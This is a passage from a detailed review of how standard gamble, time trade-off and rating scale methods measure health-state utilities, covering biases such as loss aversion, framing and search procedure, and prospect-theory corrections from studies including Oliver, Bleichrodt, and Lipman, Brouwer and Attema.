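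Oliver (2003), in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, reviewed five studies of this kind. They mostly agree that replacing the better outcome of the gamble makes little difference, but replacing death with something milder tends to raise the value. Oliver then tested this on 30 students and graduates in London. To avoid misunderstandings about health states, every outcome was a number of years in good health. Forty years had a utility of 1 and immediate death a utility of 0. Participants valued 20 years using four different gambles, and Oliver converted the answers to this scale by chaining.

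| Gamble offered in place of 20 certain years | Median utility of 20 years |
|---|---|
| 40 years or immediate death | 0.90 |
| 30 years or immediate death | 0.92 |
| 30 years or 10 years | 0.94 |
| 40 years or 10 years | 0.96 |

The second figure does not differ significantly from the first, but the third and fourth do. The median value of 10 years was 0.75. Someone who values 10 years at 0.75 and 20 years at 0.90 should exchange 20 certain years for a 60% chance of 40 years and a 40% chance of 10, since 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90. To produce a chained value of 0.96, they would have to insist on an 84% chance of 40 years. People seem to insist on good odds even when losing the gamble would leave them with 10 years to live instead of killing them.

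Loss aversion would cause an error in this direction. If this person measures gains and losses relative to the 20 certain years, and losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, they will require a 72% chance of the better outcome before accepting the gamble. That explains about half of the excess.

Oliver also checked whether prospect theory could reconcile the answers. Without adjustment, three of the seven comparisons between a direct and a chained value showed a significant difference. Adjusting for both loss aversion and probability weighting, with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, still left three. Adjusting for probability weighting alone left five, and adjusting for loss aversion alone left one. Oliver considers the last version promising but warns that the sample was small. That adjustment also calls for caution because it widened the range of the median values of 20 years, which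 then ran from 0.79 to 0.88. It also made the answers vary more from person to person, so a difference was harder to detect.

The surveys of seizures and SF-6D health states described earlier both used chaining with a milder outcome in place of death, so their values are probably higher than direct gambles would have given. Oliver points out that nobody knows which value, the chained or the direct one, is closer to what people really think, if either is.

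Changing how long the outcomes last can also change the answer. Bleichrodt and colleagues gave standard gambles to 65 economics students in Murcia, Spain. One illness involved some trouble with walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety. The median indifference probability was 0.58 when the illness and full health would both last 13 years, 0.68 for 24 years and 0.72 for 38 years. This is consistent with expected utility theory but not with the QALY calculation, which multiplies the number of years by one fixed value for the illness.

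### Asking for a sure outcome instead of a probability

*Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985) describes four experiments that used pairs of linked questions. Suppose a participant says that an even chance of $200 or nothing is as good as $80 for certain. The researchers later ask the same person what chance of $200 would be as good as $80 for certain. To be consistent, the participant should answer 50%. The experiments covered gains and losses and both orders of the questions, and Hershey and Schoemaker found serious inconsistencies in all four.

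These results count against probability weighting by itself, as well as expected utility. Someone who distorts probabilities would presumably give a 50% chance the same distorted weight in both questions, and so would still answer 50%. Hershey and Schoemaker explain the results by a shift in the reference point. When participants name a sure amount, they can see each result of the gamble as a gain or as nothing lost. When they name a probability, they may feel that the $80 is already theirs. Ending up with nothing then feels like losing $80, so they want better odds. Hershey and Schoemaker also considered random error, anchoring on an earlier number, regret and several other causes, each of which could produce some bias but could not explain the whole pattern alone.

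Johnson and Schkade compared the same two methods in *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989). They found that the bias could change in both size and direction, depending on the probability in the gamble, the distance between its outcomes, and whether participants were given an explicit starting number. So subtracting a fixed amount from every answer would not remove the bias. Participants who used rules of thumb showed more bias than those who weighed each outcome by its probability.

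Morrison (2000), in *Expected Utility and the Endowment Effect*, tested whether people are indifferent between options they report as equally good. Twenty-eight students at the University of Nottingham considered four serious injuries, such as losing a leg or becoming deaf. For each injury, they stated what risk of death would make a cure as good as living with the injury. They then started from that gamble and named a guaranteed outcome that was equally good. A week later, Morrison asked them to choose between the starting point of each question and their answer. If the two were equally good, they should have chosen each about equally often.

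In the standard gamble questions, students preferred their own gamble 59 times and the injury 31 times, and called them equal 22 times. The preference for their own gamble was significant for paralysis and brain damage but not for deafness, and for the lost leg slightly more students preferred the injury. In the certainty equivalent questions, which asked for a certain outcome, they preferred their own answer 78 times and the starting point 5 times. Morrison attributes this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they think of it as theirs. To give up the injury they imagined having, students asked for a gamble that was better than the injury, not just equal to it. Another possible cause is that the answer sheet listed fixed percentages, and a cautious student might have picked the next safer one. With either cause, the indifference probabilities for paralysis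 and brain damage were too high, though the standard gamble did better on this test than the certainty equivalent.

### Making both options risky

If the trouble comes from comparing a certain outcome with a risky one, removing the certain outcome should change the results. In *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*, Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) compared the standard gamble with questions in which both options carried a risk, and found that the standard gamble gave substantially higher utilities. As explanations, they considered alternatives to expected utility, but also that people may favour whatever they see as the status quo, and that they may find questions with two risky options harder.

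The difference was large among the students in Murcia. Bleichrodt and colleagues asked them what chance of full health would be as good as a 35% chance of living with an illness, with death as the alternative in both cases. For 24 years with the illness described above, the median answer was 17%, which implies a utility of 0.17/0.35, or 0.49. The same students' median standard gamble answer was 0.68. For a worse illness, the utilities were 0.37 with two risky options and 0.57 with the standard gamble. Over ten years, either gap amounts to about 2 QALYs. The students always answered the standard gamble questions in the first session and the questions with two risky options in the third, so practice might have contributed to the gaps, although the researchers found no sign that the order mattered.

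Unlike the standard gamble values, the values from two risky options also did not change significantly with the length of the illness. Both findings suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from the certain option. But *Testing the internal consistency of the lottery equivalents method using health outcomes* (Oliver, 2005) repeated the chaining test with two risky options, and the direct and chained values still disagreed to some extent.

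### Describing the same gamble in different words

An operation that succeeds in 90% of patients fails in the other 10%, so people's answers shouldn't depend on which figure the interviewer mentions. Oliver tested this in *Testing the internal consistency of the standard gamble in 'success' and 'failure' frames* (2004). People valued the health outcomes significantly more highly when the question gave the treatment's chance of failure rather than its chance of success. They apparently became more cautious and demanded better odds before accepting the treatment.

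Oliver expected the failure wording to increase loss aversion and the success wording to reduce it. If loss aversion causes the chaining inconsistency, the success wording should have made it smaller, but the inconsistency was equally pronounced with both wordings. Oliver suggests that the standard gamble may provoke strong loss aversion whatever the wording, because people must always put something certain at risk. But we would also expect this result if something other than loss aversion caused the inconsistency.

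Changing one word in the description of an illness can also change the values people give. In *Parents of healthy children assign lower quality of life measure to scenarios* (2019), researchers randomly gave parents at children's clinics in Indianapolis one of two versions of three medical scenarios. The versions differed only in whether they called the disease "cancer" or "a serious illness", and parents gave lower values when they read "cancer". This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the effect of success and failure wording, because a parent might reasonably infer something about cancer that the description leaves out, whereas a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure are the same fact.

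### The route to the indifference point

The series of choices used to find an indifference point also affects the result. *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations* (Lenert, Cher and colleagues, 1998) compared one-way titration with the alternating odds of ping-pong. Healthy volunteers were randomly assigned to one of two computer programs, both of which described life with Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder that can cause severe anaemia and chronic bone pain. Titration gave values 0.10 to 0.15 higher, both in standard gambles and in time trade-offs. This effect added to the difference between those two methods, so values for the same state could differ by as much as 0.28 depending on the procedure. The effect persisted when the volunteers repeated the task in the following weeks. Because assignment was random and the programs differed only in how they searched, the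 search procedure is the most likely cause.

In *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants of the standard gamble method*, Brazier and Dolan (2005) found a similar shift and an effect of order. Their 58 participants, staff and students at the University of Sheffield's medical school, valued seven SF-6D states. One group valued four states by ping-pong and then three by titration. The other valued the same states in the same order but used titration first. The two groups gave the states almost identical scores on a rating scale, so any difference between their gamble answers was unlikely to come from different opinions about health.

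On the first four states, titration gave higher average values than ping-pong, by 0.04, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.14. The difference of 0.14 was for the worst state in the SF-6D, which participants valued directly against death. It scored 0.46 by ping-pong and 0.60 by titration. On the last three states, after the groups had swapped methods, the difference almost disappeared. Brazier and Dolan think that participants remembered their earlier answers, which lowered the titration answers of those who had begun with ping-pong and raised the ping-pong answers of those who had begun with titration. As a result, some averages were illogical. One group gave 0.748 to a state that was better in one respect, and no worse in any other, than a state it had valued at 0.754.

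The experiment does not isolate the effect of the search procedure as well as the one on Gaucher's disease, because an interviewer with a chance board ran the ping-pong questions, while participants filled in the titration questions themselves on paper. Brazier and Dolan also offer two opposite accounts of which method is at fault. Titration starts at the top of the scale, and people may not move far enough from where they start. Ping-pong begins with a 100% chance of full health, which everyone should accept, then jumps to a 10% chance, which may push people into gambling. One participant complained that ping-pong "yo's you around", whereas titration makes people more cautious. But participants on the whole found ping-pong easier, and more of them said they fully understood it.

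### What people think about during the gamble

Most of these explanations depend on what respondents attend to, which their final answers don't reveal. In *The construction of standard gamble utilities*, van Osch and Stiggelbout (2007) therefore asked 45 healthy people in the Netherlands to think aloud as they valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis on a computer, which used a ping-pong search. The two possible outcomes of the gamble were good health for the rest of the person's life expectancy and death within a week. The researchers recorded the sessions and marked each remark in which a person described one outcome as a gain or loss compared with another. For example, a person who said "I will stay healthy, or lose it all, or end up with rheumatism" was using good health as the starting point.

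Arthritis, the certain outcome, was the reference point in 52% of these remarks, good health in 45.5% and death in 2.5%. Van Osch and Stiggelbout conclude that researchers should correct standard gamble answers on the assumption that the certain outcome is the reference point. The nearly even split makes this a rough rule at best, because the answers of people whose reference point is good health need a much smaller correction. The participants were healthy, and Van Osch and Stiggelbout deliberately avoided telling them to imagine that they had the illness. Patients may think differently, as may people who are given that instruction.

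They also counted how often people mentioned each result of the gamble together with its probability. For all six states, people mentioned the chance of death more often than the chance of good health. Those who focused more on death also gave higher utilities on average, with a correlation of 0.40. This fits Wakker and Deneffe's suspicion that adjusting a probability makes the risk stand out, an effect known as scale compatibility. The correlation alone can't establish this, because people who are more afraid of dying would both talk about death more and demand better odds.

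In the recordings, people also raised considerations that the standard gamble formula leaves out. They often asked whether they could still do what mattered to them, such as play sports, live independently or raise their children. Some expected to get used to the illness or control the pain with medication, although the description mentioned neither. Others thought a severe state would be bearable for ten years but not for fifty-five. Two people who give different numbers may therefore be valuing different futures. About half of the participants were university students, and some found it hard to talk while choosing, so the percentages may not hold for the general public.

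### People who refuse any risk of death

One mother in that study refused the gamble, explaining, "I still have to care for my children". Some respondents refuse any risk at all, at least for milder conditions. *Utilities of the Post-anesthesia State derived by the Standard Gamble method* (Rashiq, Edlund and Dick, 2006) asked 100 adults who were about to have surgery to value postoperative pain, nausea, vomiting, muscle ache and difficulty urinating. The median utilities were all very close to 1 and did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that patients did not think avoiding these problems was worth even a minuscule risk of death. A fifth of the volunteers could not show that they understood the task.

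A gamble against death can't distinguish vomiting from muscle ache, or other mild conditions from each other, so a value model trained on these answers would learn almost nothing about which side effect to avoid first.

The utility recorded for someone who refuses to gamble also depends on the design of the interview. In *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble utility scores*, the highest possible value was 0.95, so anyone who refused got 0.95. Brazier and Dolan's ping-pong procedure gave 0.975 to people who still kept the illness when the chance of full health was 95%, and their titration sheet allowed a value of 1. Over ten years, a safe cure for the same person's illness would gain 0.5, 0.25 or 0 QALYs, depending on the procedure. If the cure cost £20,000, that would be £40,000 per QALY with the first value and £80,000 with the second, while the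 third would show no benefit.

The procedure also affects how often people refuse all risk. Brazier and Dolan's participants did so in 25 of 203 valuations by titration, but in 6 of 203 by ping-pong. These refusals probably explain part of the difference between the two averages. Titration may let people decide that no risk is acceptable, or it may encourage them to stay at the top of the list, where they began.

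Personal circumstances can also affect the answers. In the study of caregivers, which combined three surveys, people who cared for others were at the 0.95 ceiling more often than people who did not for almost every health state, although few of the differences were statistically significant. A parent who refuses to gamble because of their children is not necessarily making a mistake. The scale sets the utility of death at 0 for everyone, however much they have to lose by dying. Two people may find arthritis equally unpleasant, but if death is worse for one of them, arthritis will be closer to full health on that person's scale. Including many parents in a sample will then make arthritis look milder on average, even if they dislike it as much as everyone else does.

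### Whether the interview creates the preference

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question supplies. Economists usually assume that the preference already exists and that a good question reveals it. But few people have ever considered what risk of death they would accept to cure moderate arthritis. If they have to work out an answer on the spot, the first number they see, the wording and the previous question will all influence it. Lenert and colleagues conclude from their own results that the search for a utility strongly influences the value, and may even create it.

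But people do not construct their preferences entirely while answering. All the Murcia students whose answers Bleichrodt and colleagues analysed valued the milder illness above the worse one with every method, though the sizes of the values differed between methods. Brazier and Dolan note that, in their study and others, the choice of procedure did not change how people ranked health states. People rank states inconsistently more often when the states are similar or the survey is long. In a Korean survey of 407 people, *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, 125 gave inconsistent answers to the standard gamble. But 84 also did so on a rating scale, which involves no gamble, so inattention or unclear descriptions probably play a part. The evidence that people construct their preferences is strongest for the distances between outcomes, which the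 standard gamble is supposed to measure.

Brazier and Dolan favour a middle position, taken from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, that people have "stable values of moderate complexity" but need time to work out what those values imply for an unfamiliar question. Brazier and Dolan therefore recommend longer interviews in which people can reflect, instead of large, quick surveys. Repeating the task may not be enough, since the volunteers in the Gaucher's disease experiment showed no sign of settling on one value.

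Someone who wants to use gamble answers as training targets despite these problems can argue that averaging many answers should remove random errors, and that a model of how people respond should remove systematic ones.

Averaging removes errors only if they cancel out. The choice of search procedure changes the average itself, so surveying more people would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.10 to 0.15 gap between procedures. In *QALYs without bias?* (2019), an experiment with 97 people, the average answers to several questions also changed significantly when researchers repeated the questions, although people who gave high answers the first time tended to do so again.

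Even errors that are equally likely in both directions can bias a utility. Suppose someone would need an 80% chance of full health to risk ending up in a state worse than death, so that the state's utility is −4. If they say 70% half the time and 90% the other half, their average answer is correct, but the two answers convert to utilities of about −2.3 and −9, which average −5.7. A researcher could average the probabilities before converting them, but most surveys ask each person only once. Hershey and Schoemaker found that random errors can also become systematic when one answer is used in the next question. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats noise in a lottery's expected utility separately from noise in the sure amount that a person considers equal to it. Assuming that people's preferences are spread symmetrically around indifference may be less reasonable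 when the noise is in the expected utility. So a researcher has to know where the noise occurs before relying on an average.

The case for modelling systematic effects is better. Bleichrodt and colleagues used five lottery methods, giving ten pairs to compare for each illness and duration. Under expected utility, with every year of life counting equally, six to nine of the ten pairs differed significantly. Under prospect theory with the 1992 estimates, four to seven did. When the researchers fitted prospect theory's parameters to their participants' answers, only one to four did. But they chose those parameters to make the methods agree as closely as possible, so some improvement was expected. A stronger test would apply the same parameters to new people or new questions. Oliver's chaining experiment comes closer to this, since the 1992 estimates came from other people's choices about money.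 In that experiment, full prospect theory did no better than expected utility.

The Murcia data also suggest that no single mechanism explains all the disagreements between methods. Bleichrodt and colleagues tried models in which people value outcomes differently when one option is certain. These models could explain why the standard gamble gave higher values than questions with two risky options, but not why methods with a certain option disagreed with one another. Prospect theory explained those disagreements better. A full model would also need to account for which reference point each respondent used and, given Brazier and Dolan's result, which questions came earlier in the interview.

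Such a model can make two procedures agree without establishing which was right. An analyst could close the gap that Lenert and colleagues found by subtracting about 0.12 from every titration answer, or by adding 0.12 to every ping-pong answer. The economist Robert Sugden, in *Debiasing or regularisation?* (2022), distinguishes two ways to understand a corrected utility. The first is that the person already had a true preference, and the correction removes the errors that hid it. The second is that the correction turns inconsistent answers into consistent numbers that an analyst can use, whether or not the person already had such a preference. If the interview creates part of the value, only the second reading can apply to that part. The analyst then needs another basis for choosing between 0.46 and 0.60 for the worst SF-6D state, such as whether respondents still accept the resulting decisions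 after someone explains them.

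## Comparisons with other methods, and corrections for bias

We can also judge a standard gamble answer by comparing it with the answer from a method that involves no risk. Health economists mainly use two such methods, the time trade-off and the rating scale. In the time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with an illness. If someone says eight healthy years are as good as ten years with arthritis, arthritis scores 8/10, or 0.80. On a rating scale, people place each illness on a line, usually with death at 0 and full health at 100, so that larger gaps stand for larger differences in how good the states are.

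The standard gamble typically gives the highest scores, the time trade-off lower ones and the rating scale the lowest, according to Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997) in *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations*. In their experiment, 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam valued a state with frequent moderate to severe pain and limits on work and leisure. Its average score was about 0.67 by standard gamble and 0.41 on a rating scale, a difference of 2.6 QALYs over ten years.

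Risk aversion could explain part of this pattern, since people as cautious as Ben would give higher scores in gambles than in questions without risk. But it can't explain why the time trade-off gives higher scores than the rating scale, since neither involves risk.

### Errors particular to each method

In 2002 the health economist Han Bleichrodt proposed that biases in both the standard gamble and the time trade-off cause the gap between their scores. *Health Utility Bias* (Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, 2010) lists the known biases and whether each one raises or lowers the scores.

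| Bias | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Up | Up | No effect |
| Probability weighting | Up | No effect | No effect |
| Extra attention to whatever the respondent adjusts | Unclear | Up | No effect |
| Valuing later years of life less than earlier ones | No effect | Down | No effect |

In the time trade-off, the years that people give up come at the end of life. Someone who values later years less will give up more of them, which makes the illness seem worse than that person considers it. Suppose the value of a period in full health is proportional to the number of years raised to the power 0.8. A person who considers eight healthy years as good as ten years with arthritis then values arthritis at 0.8^0.8, or 0.84, instead of the 0.80 given by dividing eight by ten.

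Loss aversion works the other way. If this person treats ten years with arthritis as the starting point, switching to eight healthy years means better health for eight years but the loss of two years of life. If U is the utility of arthritis, losses count twice as much as gains, and all years are equally valuable, then the gain is 8 × (1 − U) and the weighted loss is 2 × 2 × U. These are equal at indifference, so U is 8/12, or about 0.67. The person was reluctant to lose years of life, so they gave up fewer than they would have without loss aversion.

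The time trade-off has biases in both directions, which might cancel, while the known biases in the standard gamble mostly raise its scores. This is the main argument for trusting the time trade-off more, and it depends on the time trade-off's upward and downward biases being similar in size.

Rating scales have a different problem. People tend to spread the states they see over the whole line, so a state's score depends on what else is on the list. Bleichrodt and Johannesson gave two groups of students four states in common and two that differed. In the first group, at least one of the extra states was milder than a moderate state that both groups rated, and the moderate state averaged 0.62. In the second group, both extra states were worse than the moderate state, which averaged 0.71. The two groups' standard gamble answers for that state did not differ significantly, so the students in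 the two groups were probably similar.

This also makes it difficult to convert rating scale scores into standard gamble scores. George Torrance, a Canadian health economist, proposed the formula 1 − SG = (1 − RS)^β, where SG is the standard gamble score, RS is the rating scale score and β reflects attitude to risk. Bleichrodt and Johannesson's estimates of β ranged from 1.6 to 2.7, depending on the group, the health state and its duration. A rating of 0.70 would convert to a utility of 0.85 with the lowest estimate and 0.96 with the highest. These results do not support Dyer and Sarin's hope that a few gambles could provide one conversion for a whole set of riskless values.

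### Pooling 27 studies

Doctor and colleagues tried to use rating scales, pooled across many studies, as a benchmark for the other two methods, even though they would not trust a rating scale in any single study. If the surrounding states raise a score in some studies and lower it in others, pooling should shrink the error, though it would not remove a bias that always runs in the same direction.

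They searched the literature from 1976 to 2004 and conference abstracts, and asked five experts for anything they had missed. They included a study only if the same people valued the same described health states on a rating scale and by at least one of the other methods, and considered those states better than death. This left 19 comparisons of the rating scale with the time trade-off (2,206 respondents) and 16 with the standard gamble (1,318 respondents).

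For each study, Doctor and colleagues subtracted the other method's average score from the average rating, then divided the result by the standard deviation of the differences between people's two scores. The published reports rarely gave that standard deviation, so they estimated it using correlations from two studies, one of them *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods* (Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel, 1997). They then pooled the resulting effect sizes in a model that allows the true difference to vary between studies.

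| Comparison | Pooled effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale minus time trade-off | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
| Rating scale minus standard gamble, uncorrected | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.19 |
| Rating scale minus standard gamble, corrected for probability weighting | −0.09 | −0.13 to −0.05 |
| Rating scale minus standard gamble, also corrected for loss aversion and framing | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

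Doctor and colleagues found only half of the usual order. Ratings did not differ significantly from time trade-off scores, but they were clearly lower than standard gamble scores until the prospect theory correction was applied. The correction used Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates and took the sure outcome as the reference point. This version of the formula turns 0.90 into 0.65. Doctor and colleagues concluded that the biases of the time trade-off largely cancel and that the standard gamble needs correcting.

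The benchmark may not be neutral. The effect of the surrounding states would not average out if researchers tend to choose similar sets of states, such as sets with many severe states and few mild ones. Doctor and colleagues concede that rating scales may have an undiscovered systematic bias.

A more serious weakness is that Doctor and colleagues corrected each study's average score, not each person's answer. Suppose one respondent answers 0.50 and another 0.99. Their average is 0.745, which the correction turns into about 0.46. Correcting the answers first gives 0.29 and 0.91, which average 0.60. Across most of the scale, correcting the average gives a lower figure than averaging corrected answers. Doctor and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters, and reply that the standard errors in most of the studies were low. But a standard error falls as a sample grows, even if respondents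 disagree as much as before, and their disagreement causes the distortion. With individual corrections, the standard gamble would probably have stayed somewhat above the rating scale.

A newer review, *Do we agree on health state outcomes?* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026), finds smaller gaps between the standard gamble and the time trade-off. It covers twelve studies that compared the time trade-off with other methods, including six comparisons with the standard gamble. The standard gamble gave the higher average in five of the six, but never by more than 0.06, and was 0.03 lower in the other. In five of the comparisons, patients valued their own health, and several groups had mild problems such as short-sightedness, where scores close to 1 leave little room for a gap. The remaining comparison asked members of the Korean public to value 46 described states and found a difference of 0.03.

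The standard gamble and the time trade-off can give similar averages but very different utilities for the same person. In a Chinese study of 343 people with psoriasis, the averages differed by only 0.03, but 95% of individuals' time trade-off utilities should fall between 0.50 below and 0.44 above their standard gamble utilities. For one patient, the choice of method could change the utility more than the difference between a mild and a serious illness would. That might be acceptable in a value model for a whole population, but not in one meant to represent a particular person.

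### Corrections that borrow their parameters

The prospect theory correction requires estimates of a person's loss aversion and probability weighting. Most studies have taken these estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money.

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) applied the correction to the standard gamble and the certainty equivalent. The raw answers to the two kinds of question implied different utilities, as in Hershey and Schoemaker's experiments, but the correction removed the discrepancy. The results fit Hershey and Schoemaker's account of a shifting reference point, since people seemed to use death as the reference point in certainty equivalent questions and the sure outcome in standard gambles.

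*The construction of health state utilities* (van Osch, 2007) describes a Dutch experiment in which the choice of reference point mattered a great deal. Forty-five healthy people valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis with standard gambles and time trade-offs, and the analysis included 43 of them. The researchers corrected the standard gamble answers in three ways, assuming that people's reference point was full health, death or the illness.

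- Full health as the reference point: the correction hardly changed the average scores, which stayed well above those of the time trade-off.
- Death as the reference point: the corrected scores were close to those of the time trade-off, with no significant difference.
- The illness as the reference point: the corrected scores were the lowest of all, and below those of the time trade-off.

Death would be the best starting point if agreement were the test, but only 2.5% of the relevant remarks in van Osch and Stiggelbout's think-aloud study, also about arthritis, used it. Van Osch prefers the version that starts from the illness, partly because death is remote from a healthy person's situation. If the illness is the right starting point, the time trade-off scores were also too high. The only correction available for them at the time, which adjusted for the lower value of later years, barely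 changed the averages, so it could not have offset upward bias from loss aversion.

The experiment in Murcia shows how the reference point affects questions with two risky options. Under expected utility, the students' answers to those questions imply a utility of 0.49 for 24 years with the milder illness. Under prospect theory, with the experiment's median estimates, the same answers imply 0.59 if the students took death as their reference point and 0.40 if they took the illness. With those estimates, the correction lowers the standard gamble figure from 0.68 to about 0.48, which is close to the expected utility figure but not to either prospect theory figure.

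Bleichrodt and colleagues found that prospect theory made the methods with a sure option more consistent, but did not improve on expected utility for the two methods that compared risky options. They suggest that their students overweighted small probabilities less than people in other experiments did. If questions with two risky options work well enough under expected utility, a researcher could ask those and skip both the correction and the lengthy task of measuring loss aversion.

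### Measuring each person's loss aversion and probability weighting

In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema corrected the standard gamble and time trade-off answers that students in Rotterdam gave for three health states, using each student's own measurements rather than borrowed figures. They first asked the students about gambles over years of life, and worked out how each student weighted probabilities, how much more a lost year counted than a gained one, and how the value of extra years changed with their number. They used Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method for the last of these.

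The students imagined living in perfect health until 50 and then having an illness until their death at 70. The table shows the average scores of the 97 students in the analysis.

| Health state | Standard gamble, raw | Time trade-off, raw | Standard gamble, corrected | Time trade-off, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.492 |
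| Moderate problems with walking, slight problems with usual activities, slight pain | 0.706 | 0.605 | 0.456 | 0.442 |
| Moderate problems with walking and usual activities, slight problems with self-care, severe pain | 0.518 | 0.390 | 0.319 | 0.279 |

The raw scores differed significantly for all three states, but the corrected scores did not differ significantly for any of them. This is a stronger test than the one in Murcia, because the parameters came from separate questions.

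Averages also fit individuals poorly. The median student weighted losses twice as heavily as gains, close to the 1992 estimate of 2.25. But a quarter of the students weighted losses no more than gains, and another quarter weighted them more than 3.5 times as heavily. Leaving probability weighting aside, a stated 0.80 corresponds to a utility of 0.80 for someone with no loss aversion and 0.53 for someone who weights losses 3.5 times as heavily as gains. For gains, 41 of the 97 students showed the reverse of the usual probability weighting, giving small chances too little weight and large ones too much. Correcting their answers for the usual pattern would increase the error.

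The result depended on the method of calculation. Gaps of 0.09 to 0.11 remained between the two methods when the researchers fitted Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula to each student's answers instead of connecting the measured weights with straight lines. Allowing for how students valued extra years lowered the time trade-off score of the mildest state from 0.665 to 0.611, although according to the usual theory it should have raised the scores. The researchers suggest that this happened because the students treated years given up as losses, and each further lost year mattered less to them.

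The corrected scores are also very low. A year with slight problems walking and doing everyday tasks scores 0.49, about half the value of a year in full health, compared with 0.876 in the Dutch national value set. The participants were young, healthy students, who may judge illness harshly, and their raw scores were already low, but the correction moved the scores even further from the national figure. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema treat the experiment as a first test of the theory and say the corrected values need more validation before anyone relies on them.

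### Agreement as evidence of accuracy

Agreement between the two methods after correction for loss aversion cannot show that the correction used the right figure. If someone gives arthritis 0.80 by both methods, judges gains and losses relative to life with arthritis, and counts losses double, the time trade-off correction gives 0.67, as above. In the standard gamble, without probability weighting, the gain is 0.80 × (1 − U) and the weighted loss is 2 × 0.20 × U. Setting these equal gives the time trade-off equation with chances in place of years, so U is again 0.67. If losses counted four times as much as gains, both corrected scores would be 0.50. The two scores would match for any loss-aversion figure.

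The Rotterdam results fit this. For the mildest state, correcting only for loss aversion lowered the scores by about 0.12 under one method and 0.13 under the other, but barely changed the gap between them, from 0.085 to 0.093. When the researchers corrected the standard gamble only for probability weighting and the time trade-off only for the changing value of extra years, the gap fell to 0.032. The pattern was similar for the second state, but for the worst state neither kind of correction closed more than about a quarter of the gap. The agreement between the methods therefore lends some support to the correction for probability weighting, but little to the correction for loss aversion, which lowered the scores at least as much.

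Doctor and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting methods to agree. If two methods give the same illness different scores, the result of an economic evaluation depends on which method the analyst chose, and there is no agreed true value to check them against. The usual idea of a rational preference also requires agreement. In *Decisions About Health*, Lipman (2020) gives the example of someone who prefers a seated desk to a standing one, and who should therefore also be willing to pay more for the seated desk. If two corrected scores disagree, at least one is still wrong, but both could be wrong even if they agree, because they may share an error.

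Dyer and Sarin's distinction gives a reason not to expect the methods to agree, since the standard gamble should measure utility and the other two riskless value. Doctor and colleagues answer that this theory has lost support because it assumes that people obey expected utility, which they often don't, and because it has trouble explaining attitudes to small and large risks together. If expected utility explained why a person turns down modest bets, that person would also have to turn down absurdly good large ones. Doctor and colleagues therefore attribute risk attitudes to how people treat probabilities and losses, which leaves a single utility for risky and riskless choices. They cite experiments in which the gap between risky and riskless utilities largely closed once researchers allowed for these effects.

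This reply is persuasive about how people choose. But it means the correction removes the respondent's risk attitude along with any mistakes, which brings the corrected score closer to a riskless value. Gafni and others who use the standard gamble because it includes attitudes to risk would lose what they wanted from it.

### Asking respondents about their scores

In two later experiments, respondents judged whether their own scores were right. In *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2020), 119 students valued health states by both methods, then chose the score that better reflected their opinion and could change it. They tended to choose the time trade-off score, especially for severe states, and on average they adjusted their scores downwards. Both results suggest that raw standard gamble scores are too high, and the downward adjustments suggest that time trade-off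 scores are too.

Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, used a similar check to test a correction. In interviews, 150 members of the Dutch public valued six health states by time trade-off. The interviewer then explained how health services use the scores, showed people the scores their answers implied and let them change each one with a slider. Separately, the researchers measured people's loss aversion and how they valued later years, and used these measurements to calculate corrected scores. The experiment did not include standard gambles, but it is relevant to them because the loss aversion correction is the same for both methods.

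Most of the changes people made were in the direction the correction predicted, clearly so for four of the six states. But the correction changed the averages more than people's own adjustments did. One moderate state averaged 0.80 in the original answers, 0.76 after people's adjustments and 0.70 after the correction. The corresponding averages for the worst state were −0.68, −0.72 and −0.94. Under another assumption about the reference point for states worse than death, its corrected average was −3.41. The researchers think they may have overcorrected.

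People's own adjustments may also have been too small. Depending on the state, between 38% and 69% of people left the score unchanged, and people can anchor on a number already on the screen. The slider stopped at −1, so nobody could have confirmed a score of −3.41. The experiment supports the direction of the correction but not its full size.

### Whether the corrections remove mistakes

Correcting for loss aversion and probability weighting seems to assume that both are errors. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker defend the correction by arguing that expected utility can be the right guide to decisions even if it describes people's answers badly. On this view, treating a raw answer of 0.90 as a utility would build the respondent's departures from expected utility into the recommendation.

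In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema make a weaker claim. They decline to call loss aversion irrational, and by "bias" they mean only that people answer differently from how the scoring formula assumes. Such a bias means that 0.90 may not be the number the formula is supposed to find, even if the person has made no mistake. It does not settle which treatment a doctor should recommend to someone who, on reflection, still gives more weight to losses than to gains.

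The respondents' adjustments do not settle this either, because people were judging how good a health state was, not which risks they would take to escape it. If Ben saw his gamble answer of 0.90 on a scale from death to full health, he might well lower it to 0.81, which is how good life with the illness feels to him, but he could still refuse an operation that kills 15% of patients.

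## Studies that follow people over time and into real choices

Ben's answer of 0.90 would be a poor training target, corrected or not, if he would have said 0.70 a month later. Test-retest reliability is how closely people's answers agree when researchers ask the same questions again. A changed answer is a sign of error unless the person's situation or outlook has changed. People can also give the same wrong answer twice, just as two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

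### Stable averages, stable rankings and stable answers

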